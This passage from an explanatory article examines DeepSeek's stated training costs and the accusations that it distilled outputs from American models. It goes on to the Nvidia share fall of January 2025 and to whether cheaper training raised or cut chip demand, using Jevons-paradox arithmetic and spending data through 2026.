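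A prospectus could settle much of this, as prospectuses did for MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek has hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare for a possible Shanghai listing, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). In October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) put the listing in early 2027 at the earliest. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December 2026.

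### Did other companies bear part of the cost?

DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from an R1-series model that it had paid to develop itself. It has also been accused of training on the outputs of American models, which other companies had paid to develop.

Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. The same week, Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, which would break OpenAI's terms of service. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI formally accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, and said DeepSeek was using the results to train R1's successors.

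Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek. It attributed 3.4 million to another Chinese developer, Moonshot, and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said DeepSeek had sought examples of reasoning and used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. It did not date the activity or connect it to V3.

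The 150,000 exchanges are very little text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3. They could matter more in post-training, which uses far less data. For example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to teach smaller models to reason like R1.

American officials have since made broader accusations. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns by entities mainly in China. He added that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted by Asia Times). In September several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*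 (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice. The newest claim, in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), also concerns later models.

In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees reviewing the R1 paper for Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They acknowledged that the base model, V3, had trained on web pages and so had taken in any AI-generated text already there. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not used OpenAI's examples, but other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method could succeed without them. This is fairly good evidence that R1 did not need OpenAI's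 outputs. It is weaker evidence about V3, for which DeepSeek has not published the training data, and it does not cover what the company did afterwards.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A developer can use distillation to speed up or skip some phases of development, mostly by generating training data, but cannot copy a whole model that way.

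Even if the accusation is true of V3, the GPU-hours stay the same, because a chip does the same arithmetic on a token whether a person or OpenAI's model wrote it. But some of V3's ability would have come from research that OpenAI paid for, which the $5.576 million does not include. The price of the outputs would not cover that research. For example, if Claude's answers averaged 4,000 tokens, 150,000 answers would cost about $15,000 at the $25 per million tokens that Zhang gives for Claude Opus 5, a recent Anthropic model. At that price, Anthropic needs many customers to recover its research spending, and a competitor that trains on the answers gets some of the benefit of that research for very little money.

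## Why did Nvidia's shares fall, and did cheaper training reduce demand for chips?

Nvidia's shares fell about a month after DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure in late December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and two days later American AI shares were still rising because President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and Nvidia's shares closed just under 17% down that day. A Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, put the loss in market value at $593 billion, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Bloomberg put it at $589 billion.

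The V3 report was a technical paper about a model that few people outside the field had tried. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention in December, and he found R1 much less interesting as engineering. But R1 gave non-specialists more to notice. Users could try it for free and see its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 hid. Developers paid $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1-preview. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, Taboga (2026) follows market commentary in dating the main price move to 24–27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated.

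DeepSeek had given no training cost for R1, the model in the news, so people used V3's, the only figure available. The mix-up has persisted in later work such as *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives R1 a training cost of "under $6 million" without mentioning V3. It barely changes the total, since R1's extra training cost only $294,000.

### What the investors' fear assumed

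Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that if DeepSeek really had found a better method, it could mean "less demand for chips" and less need for data centres and power stations. A cheap training run would have that effect only if other developers could copy the method and the amount of AI the world wants stayed roughly fixed. For example, if training a leading model took $6 million of computing instead of $60 million, developers who wanted the same number of equally good models would need a tenth of the chips to train them.

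The $6 million figure is a sound estimate for the final training run, though it leaves out the research that made the run possible. Other labs could also realistically copy DeepSeek's methods, because DeepSeek had published them, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to adopt any improvements almost immediately. The argument that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips failed because it assumed that the amount of AI would stay fixed.

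Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, is a rough guide to how much use has grown. Taboga estimates that it handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out, 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026, about 110 times as many as at the start. Some of that growth must reflect OpenRouter's own rising popularity, and newer models also use more tokens per task. But even a small fraction of that growth would mean that total use was far from fixed.

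A one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth only half as much would have been enough to justify the 17% fall in its shares, so the fall does not mean investors were sure that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei called the fall "baffling" because he thought DeepSeek's releases were clearly not bad for Nvidia. It is easier to understand as a response to a risk that most investors had not considered a week earlier and could not yet rule out.

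### Was the cost claim really the cause?

The pattern of losses on 27 January is consistent with investors fearing that demand for chips would fall. Broadcom and Marvell, which also make chips for data centres, fell 17.4% and 19.1%, and power companies fell too. The big buyers of chips did much better. Alphabet lost 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, while Amazon rose 0.2% and Meta 1.9%. If investors had mainly feared that a Chinese competitor would take customers from American AI companies, the buyers would probably have fared worse and the chipmakers better.

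In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, another Chinese model close to the best American ones, but it charged near-frontier prices and did not claim unusually cheap training. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, as it had in the DeepSeek sell-off of 2025, but Nvidia fell less than it had then, by 4.6%. The heaviest losses that Taboga reports were at the rival Chinese developers Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which fell 35.1%, and MiniMax, which fell 17.1%. This supports the view that the claim of low cost caused Nvidia's fall in 2025.

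Taboga does not try to isolate the effect of either release. Both came during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Analysts quoted by Reuters in the Deccan Herald gave further reasons for the size of the 2025 shock: American technology shares were expensive, investors expected a handful of companies to stay dominant, and DeepSeek was almost unknown. These factors explain why the reaction was so strong, but the news itself was still the cost claim.

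Nvidia's shares regained some of the loss the next day and were 58% above their post-crash level a year later, according to Reinicke's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Nvidia's shares closed at a record $208.26, nearly 76% above their close on 27 January 2025, according to The National (2026). The gain was about 46% when measured from the price before the fall.

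### Two versions of the Jevons paradox

Some people in the industry argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. They cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

The effect is not automatic. Demand for chips depends on the number of tasks multiplied by the computing each task needs. If a task comes to need a quarter of the computing, then

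new chip demand ÷ old chip demand = growth in use ÷ 4,

so demand rises only if use grows more than fourfold. Economists describe how strongly use responds to price with a number called elasticity. If the price also falls to a quarter and the elasticity is ε, use grows by a factor of 4 to the power ε.

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Chip demand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (use is fixed) | none | a quarter |
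| 0.5 | 2-fold | half |
| 1 | 4-fold | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8-fold | double |

The paradox occurs only when the elasticity is above 1. In the second row, people use twice as much AI because it is cheaper, but chipmakers still lose half their sales.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument in January 2025, when he said that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper. Amodei's version is about developers. In his example, a $10 million model can solve 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model can solve 60%. If better methods halve the cost, a developer can reach 60% for $50 million. Amodei expected the developer to keep spending $100 million or more, because a model that solves even more tasks is worth the money. He thought investors were wrong to treat AI "as if AI is a single thing of constant quality".

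Nadella's argument depends on a large increase in use. Amodei's could hold with the same number of users, as long as better models remain worth paying for. If he is right, companies would use more computing for research and training.

The earliest evidence came from SemiAnalysis, four days after the crash. Patel and colleagues called the Jevons paradox "overhyped" but closer to reality than the idea that the world now had too many chips. They reported that DeepSeek's models had already created enough demand to affect prices for H100s and the newer H200s. That counts against an immediate glut, but a few days of prices during a rush to try a famous new model are weak evidence of demand over several years.

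### Spending and chip sales since 2025

Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled about $410 billion in 2025. In January 2026, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected about $475 billion for 2026, but by spring the companies' own plans came to about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. After the companies reported second-quarter results, EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* listed plans of $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet and $130–145 billion for Meta. In October, Fortune put Microsoft's plans at about $170 billion. Together, these plans total $715–740 billion, roughly three quarters more than in 2025.

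Not all of this spending buys more computing. Amazon, for instance, blamed rising memory prices when it raised its plan by $20 billion. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that doubles it about every nine months. Growth had been faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, and Epoch found no statistically significant slowdown since. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

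The investors' prediction therefore failed, at least over the first two years. The same data also show no sign that DeepSeek boosted chip sales. Epoch's growth rate covers the year before V3 and the nearly two years after it, and sales seem to have grown at much the same rate throughout.

The increases that Nadella and Amodei expected both took place at OpenAI, which used more computing for research and training and more for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Research and training took more than half of OpenAI's computing in 2024 and about half in 2025. Even if their share in 2024 was three quarters, a fourfold rise in the total would mean nearly three times as much computing for research and training, and eight times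 as much for serving users.

DeepSeek's own next generation fits Amodei's argument well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about three times V3's pre-training compute. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the training in detail but gives no GPU-hours or cost there. At V3's speed and $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training would have cost about $16 million, though the new design may have run at quite a different speed.

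DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. That works out at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash's base version beat that of V3.2, an improved V3 of the same size, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek could have stopped there, with a better model that took less computing to train, but it also trained one with three times as much computing as V3. Its infrastructure spending rose steeply in the same period.

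However, Nvidia won't necessarily sell more chips if DeepSeek uses more computing power. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run best on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

### Why rising sales do not prove the paradox

Taboga describes the growth in Nvidia's revenue as an example of the Jevons paradox. Revenue growth alone is not enough to establish this, because demand for AI was also growing for other reasons. Models improved, companies competed to build the best one, and reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) needed many more tokens per task.

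Suppose that, with no gain in efficiency, AI use would have grown eightfold over some period, and chip demand with it. Now suppose that each task comes to need a quarter of the computing, and the lower price doubles use again, to 16 times the starting level. Chip demand then grows fourfold (16 ÷ 4), to half the level it would have reached without the efficiency gain. Someone who saw only that sales had quadrupled could easily mistake this for the Jevons paradox, even though efficiency reduced demand.

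Ruling that case out would require knowing how much use responds to price alone, and OpenRouter's data provide limited evidence. Between January 2025 and July 2026, use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose nearly 40-fold, while use of all other models, including the cheap Chinese ones, rose more than 200-fold. Users evidently care about price, but some of them just switched models. The four companies' share fell only from 64% to 62% in the year after R1, then to 23% in the following six months, when many other cheap models were available.

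Prices have also fallen so fast that even enormous growth in use might not sustain demand for chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of language model performance falls by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Over 18 months, the slower rate compounds to 27-fold and the faster one to 27,000-fold. OpenRouter's 110-fold growth is more than enough to offset the slower decline but far too small to offset the faster one. If users had been content with the quality of early 2025, chip demand might well have fallen. But they moved to better models that need more computing, which suggests that rising quality sustained much of the demand that the simple version of the paradox attributes to lower prices.

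This makes Amodei's version the more convincing of the two, although it is hard to prove for the same reason. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers were therefore increasing their training runs long before DeepSeek, while methods kept improving, as Amodei would predict. But they might have spent just as much, or more, if methods had improved more slowly.

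### The case that the spending is excessive

Companies' large chip purchases may still prove to be a mistake. In June 2026, an analysis on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. S&P Global (2026) had reported in March that spending was outpacing revenue at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft and pushing them to borrow. Meta has also committed to $279 billion in future data centre leases, which it must pay regardless of demand.

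Investors also worry about deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another, because these deals can make demand look stronger than it is. Reinicke reports particular doubt that OpenAI can spend the more than $1 trillion it has committed to infrastructure.

The main reply is that the chips are in use. S&P Global found that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply, and Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. But a shortage shows only that customers want the computing at today's prices, which may not cover what it cost to build. Cheap models from companies such as DeepSeek make that cost harder to recover because they limit what anyone can charge. If prices stayed too low, the companies that bought the chips would lose money first, and Nvidia's sales would fall only later, when those companies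 cut their orders.
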